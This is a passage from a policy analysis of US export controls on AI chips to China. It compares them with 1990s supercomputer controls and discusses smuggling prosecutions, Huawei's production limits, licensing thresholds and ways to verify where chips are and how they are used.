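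ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official chronology. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce agents visited its sites with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The listing came about 17 months after those visits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had acted too late, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid harming relations with China. Singapore's government has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

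American prosecutors have brought smaller cases. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the charges, they used a Florida company that claimed to be an estate agent but had never dealt in property, and about 400 A100s reached China before investigators stopped further shipments. On 8 December 2025 the department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their buyers. President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

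The methods resemble those of IBM's Moscow subsidiary in 1996, but the sums are much larger. The Texas case alone involved about 75 times the value of the computers the subsidiary sold to Arzamas-16, without adjusting for inflation. Chips are also easier to hide than the old computers and need less help from the manufacturer once installed.

Congress is considering further controls. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would add remote access to the export control law, giving the November rule a stronger legal basis. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and require the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export.

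Tracking was also among the ideas that GAO collected in 2000, but it then depended on an attached device that a buyer could tamper with. A modern chip can contain a secret key that is hard to copy, which allows a different method:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

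The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China, because even Hainan, the nearest province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A late reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a slow network can also delay replies from nearby chips. Like the inspections of the 1990s, this check would show roughly where the hardware was but not who was using it or for what.

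## Where the supercomputer experience applies to AI chips and where it does not

James Lewis, who helped to negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, expects the AI chip controls to fail for the same reasons as the supercomputer controls. In *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, the research institute where he now works, he recalls three problems with the MTOPS limits. Buyers could combine slower chips that needed no licence. Chips improved so fast that officials had to keep raising the limit. The controls also gave China another reason to build its own chip industry, which he ranks third in the world by production.

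William Reinsch, who ran the computer controls under President Clinton, is less certain. In his 2026 CSIS column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists high-performance computers among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged foreign substitutes. But he thinks leaks do more harm now because the United States has a hostile competitor close behind it, which it did not have before. He concludes that neither strict control nor free export works, and that innovating faster is the better course.

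Supporters of chip controls seldom cite the supercomputer controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead compares AI chips with enriched uranium, and argues that export controls have helped make catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction rare. This comparison makes the case for controls look stronger than it is, because few buyers have any use for enriched uranium, while ordinary businesses buy AI chips by the million.

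### Did the controls create the competitor?

Lewis's claim about China's chip industry is the hardest of the three to test. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) argues that American semiconductor controls only began to take shape after 2019, so they cannot have started China's drive for self-sufficiency. This overlooks the earlier MTOPS limits and the 2014 refusal to Intel, which are the kind of control Lewis has in mind. FDD's stronger argument is that the controls make China's plans much harder to carry out by restricting chipmaking tools, advanced memory and design software.

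Both sides may be partly right, because a government can want an industry for years before the industry has customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Blocking an export therefore gives a Chinese chipmaker a customer it would probably have lost to a Western competitor.

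Whether the chipmaker can serve that customer depends on its factories, and on this point Lewis accepts part of the case for controls. He wrote in an earlier CSIS article, *The End of Export Controls*, that limits on AI chips would work no better than those on high-performance computers, but that American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment had "set China back years". He recommended selling China the chips but not the equipment to make them.

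Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) see little evidence that a performance gap due to export controls lasts long. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, they cite Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the industrial revolution, which did not stop rival industries in the United States and continental Europe from acquiring the technology. But a skilled emigrant could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, which nobody can do with a modern chip factory.

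### What the computing is for

Weapons laboratories used computers to replace part of what a nuclear test would have shown, but the state still needed plutonium and missiles. An AI company uses computing to make the product itself. It trains a model by running one enormous calculation, then needs more computing for every answer the model gives. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used on a model and its scores on standard tests. On that evidence, a shortage of chips should hurt an AI company more directly than a shortage of computers hurt a weapons laboratory.

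The correlation between computing and capability does not show how much a company would lose by training with half the chips, because models that use more computing also tend to be newer and built with better methods. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that thresholds based on computing are a misleading guide to capability, and cites demonstrations that developers can match large existing models with much less computing. These replicas come after the originals, though, so a company with fewer chips may reach the same capability, but later.

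The value of a delay therefore matters more for AI than it did for warheads. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that blocking the best chips might have made sense if AI that far surpasses humans were only a few years away and required chips that only the United States had. If it is further off, China has time to develop its own chips, and the delay is worth much less.

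*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a temporary lead in computing is valuable, because whoever has the most can use stronger models to prepare countermeasures before others reach the same capability. A lead in nuclear simulation offered no comparable protection, since better computers at Lawrence Livermore did not defend anyone against Chinese warheads.

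### How many chips matter

One diverted machine could be important to a weapons laboratory. The 400 A100 chips that reached China in the Florida smuggling case have a combined theoretical speed of 7.8 petaflops at 64-bit precision. That is 7,800 times the minimum the Cox committee gave for full three-dimensional nuclear modelling, and a single A100 has almost twenty times that minimum speed.

400 chips are very few for a leading AI company. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000, and cites expert estimates that training a model could take millions by 2030. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, according to figures in Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The Texas scheme to export $160 million worth of chips was much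 larger than the Florida one, but at an assumed $30,000 each, it involved about 5,300 chips, or half a per cent of Colossus 2.

The lesson that one leak can defeat a control therefore does not apply to training the most advanced AI models. It still applies to nuclear simulation, which the U.S. government cited in 2022 as a reason for the chip rules. Leaks can also add up, and nobody outside the trade knows how many chips have leaked in total.

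Legal sales involve far more chips than smuggling. In 2025, IFP's *The H20 Problem* warned of pending exports of more than 1.3 million H20s to Chinese companies. By total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the chip rules, those equal about 195,000 H100s. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s exported in 2026 would supply China with an amount of AI computing power that its own factories could not match before 2028 or 2029. A single licensing decision can send China more chips than thousands of smuggling cases the size of the one in Florida. Most of the American computers that reached China in the 1990s were also exported legally.

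### Who can make them

The computer controls failed because buyers could build clusters from ordinary processors and network cards, which factories around the world produced cheaply. Lewis applied the same reasoning to chips in his earlier article, noting that companies make them in the billions, but they make far fewer AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in September 2026 that Nvidia would sell 5.9 million AI chips that year and that Huawei, China's leading designer, would produce 1.5 million.

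These estimates and several others measure different aspects of China's position. The unit is usually the H100-equivalent, a chip's TPP divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The two comparisons between the countries come from *US vs China*, an anonymous compilation of public data.

| Subject | Estimate | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2 | One of China's largest AI data centres | Other sites, and chips rented abroad |
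| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's | A year's production | Nvidia chips in China, and the quality of software |
| Large clusters, March 2025 | 110,000 H100-equivalents in China, 850,000 in the United States | Computing in known clusters | At least 80% of the world's cluster capacity |
| Best models, March 2026 | A gap of 2.7 percentage points | Scores on Arena, where users vote between two models' answers | Cost, and how many people each country can serve |

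The Horinger figure is uncertain. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the power supply of four buildings from their cooling equipment, then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled them. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028.

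Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is rated to do about a seventh as much arithmetic as an Nvidia chip. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the combined difference at roughly 25-fold. CFR claimed that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that such an increase would take Huawei well past what Nvidia sold in 2026.

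The main obstacle in 2026 was high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used memory from South Korea and processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

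Huawei's newer chip shows the same constraint. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C, although it also supports shorter number formats, which let it do more operations on programs that can use them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller because large ones come out faulty too often at SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC can make circuits only about half as dense as TSMC's.

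The 1990s argument from foreign availability is weaker for AI chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, so a country that the United States refuses cannot count on buying from Huawei instead. Huawei's shortage does not by itself prove that the controls work, because chips are scarce worldwide. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the whole industry. The worldwide shortage also means that refusing a licence costs the seller less. A computer maker refused a licence in 1995 lost the sale, whereas Nvidia can probably sell the same chip to another buyer.

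Chip manufacturing is concentrated, which makes AI chips more like the supercomputers of 1984 than the computers of 1998. In 1984 two countries made all the supercomputers and the controls worked fairly well, but that situation lasted only a few years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing is also temporary. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, adds that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect. The chip rules have grown in this way since 2022. They first covered sales to China, then sales in several dozen countries, and then rented computing.

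Buyers can still link weaker chips, as Lewis says. Huawei sells a system that joins 384 of its chips with very fast connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and has announced clusters of 15,488. Buyers could also link gaming cards. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Nvidia's software reserved direct data exchange for data-centre products until the start-up Tiny Corp released modified software for the RTX 4090 gaming card in June 2024. But if a country produces a twenty-fifth as much computing power as its rival, better connections help it use that power more fully without adding to it.

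### Do the limits have to rise?

The civilian limit on computers for China nearly tripled in the four years after January 1996. The licence threshold for AI chips, by contrast, has stayed at a TPP of 4,800 since October 2022, even though the technology has not slowed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. By their figures, the B300, the fastest American chip in their data, has a TPP of about 56,000, nearly 12 times the threshold.

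The limits on computers rose mainly because office machines reached them, and no government could license every sale of an office machine. AI chips face some of this pressure, because the limits now cover a gaming card, the RTX 5090. But Nvidia makes a slower version for China, so the threshold can stay where it is without closing that market. Computer makers in the 1990s rarely had reason to design a separate product for China, because the limit would soon rise.

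Under the stricter test in the 1995 Stanford study, a computer was uncontrollable once the buyer's own country made an equivalent. Huawei's 910C is at two and a half times the threshold of 4,800, so by that test the threshold is already too low. But the test considers only whether a buyer can get such a machine at all, which was appropriate for a weapons laboratory that needed one. For an AI company, the number of chips it can get also matters. As long as Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, each imported chip adds to China's total.

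Pressure has instead come through licensing policy. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of Nvidia's B300 with that of the best chip the company could sell to China. The B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of that chip when it was the H20, and 3.54 times once the government agreed to approve the H200. These ratios compare single chips, not each country's total computing power. If American chips keep doubling at the same rate and the H200 remains the best chip for China, the gap will grow to about 15-fold in three years, and Nvidia will have good reason to ask for another change.

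Whether a fixed limit becomes obsolete depends on its purpose. The nuclear calculations that worried the Cox committee needed a certain computing speed, which ordinary computers eventually passed. Any limit meant to keep others from reaching a particular AI capability will also become obsolete, because better methods keep reducing the computing that capability needs. A limit meant to keep China behind the United States instead becomes stricter as American chips improve. The November 2026 rule is hard to classify because it aims to stop the training of "advanced" models, and what counts as advanced changes every few months.

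### Data, methods and people

Nothing in AI is as scarce as nuclear test results were for a weapons programme. Researchers publish many of their methods, and companies collect much of their training data from the public internet. Khlaaf and colleagues nevertheless think that data is the distinctive part of an AI system and that controls should cover it, especially personal data that armed forces could use to choose targets. Such controls would address a different danger from the one the chip rules target.

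China's AI companies are therefore better placed than India's weapons designers were in 1998. They already have methods and skilled people, so they can use extra chips immediately. For the same reason, withholding chips should set them back more than withholding computers set back a programme with no test data. But they lack mature software. Programs on Huawei's chips probably reach a smaller share of the theoretical speed than programs on Nvidia's, which would make the real gap wider than the gap measured in H100-equivalents.

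Skilled people can also make up for some of the missing hardware. Gupta and colleagues found that the Chinese company Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, one of the best openly available models of November 2024, on H20s. Tencent used a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, and it divided the model's data among many chips so that everything fitted in memory. It also used 16-bit numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as with 32-bit ones. But nearly everyone now trains with numbers that short, and TPP already reflects this, so the speedup does not narrow the gap in the table, and Tencent still needed 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of each H100 it could not buy.

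DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the most familiar example of efficiency overcoming export controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that it relied on a few thousand H800s and clever ways of dividing up the work. The H800 was Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, which did the arithmetic AI needs just as fast but had slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers showed that good software can compensate for slow links, but they had much less need to compensate for slow chips.

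As methods become more efficient, a shortage of chips delays a laboratory rather than stopping it. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a laboratory with a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing could match the leader's present model in about three years. By then the leader, using the same methods, would have a better model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise argues that whoever has more computing will very likely stay ahead even as everyone's models improve.

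The performance of Chinese models suggests a much shorter delay than three years. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford University report from April 2026, which found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". According to *US vs China*, the gap between the best models was at least 17.5 percentage points in early 2023. Users' votes are a rough measure, because two models can please users equally on everyday questions but differ a lot on hard ones. Both countries have also released stronger models since then.

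The near-equal performance of Chinese and American models does not show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese companies have not had to rely on Huawei's. They have trained on Nvidia chips bought before the controls, bought legally afterwards, smuggled or rented abroad. In March 2025 the two countries' known clusters differed about eightfold, much less than the 25-fold difference between Nvidia and Huawei. A model trained only on Chinese chips is a better test. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained one with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If this is true, Chinese hardware can train a very large model, though the number of parameters does not show how good the model is or what it cost.

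A country also uses its chips for more than building its best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but argued that the American advantage lay in total computing power. A country with more chips can run its models for more people and try more experiments. Arena scores don't measure either of these, so the usual comparisons could be missing the controls' largest effect.

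### Seeing the chips and seeing their use

Officials in the 1990s could not tell what a computer had been calculating by visiting it, and the same is true of AI chips. According to Ansari, the export controls assume that governments can check how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop buyers from renting computing or combining slower chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. IFP thinks Tencent very likely broke the separate supercomputer rule by installing H20s, which it could buy legally at the time, in a facility that trained a large model.

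Access by outsiders was also a problem for supercomputer controls. A declassified record in the CIA's online archive lists three options for dealing with people from CoCom's target countries who wanted to use supercomputers at American universities and companies. The government could use the visa system to keep them all out, use it to keep them out with some exceptions, or allow them indirect access supervised by the supercomputers' managers. The chip rules now rely on data-centre operators much as the third option would have relied on those managers.

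The installations are now larger. A server in a weapons laboratory looked like any other server, but Cottier and Bye could estimate the computing power at Horinger from its cooling towers, without help from Huawei. A large training run also draws steady power for weeks. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training. Outsiders can therefore find a very large AI project more easily than they could a weapons simulation, though they still cannot tell what the model is for.

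Chips that measure their own use would give inspectors more information. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter.
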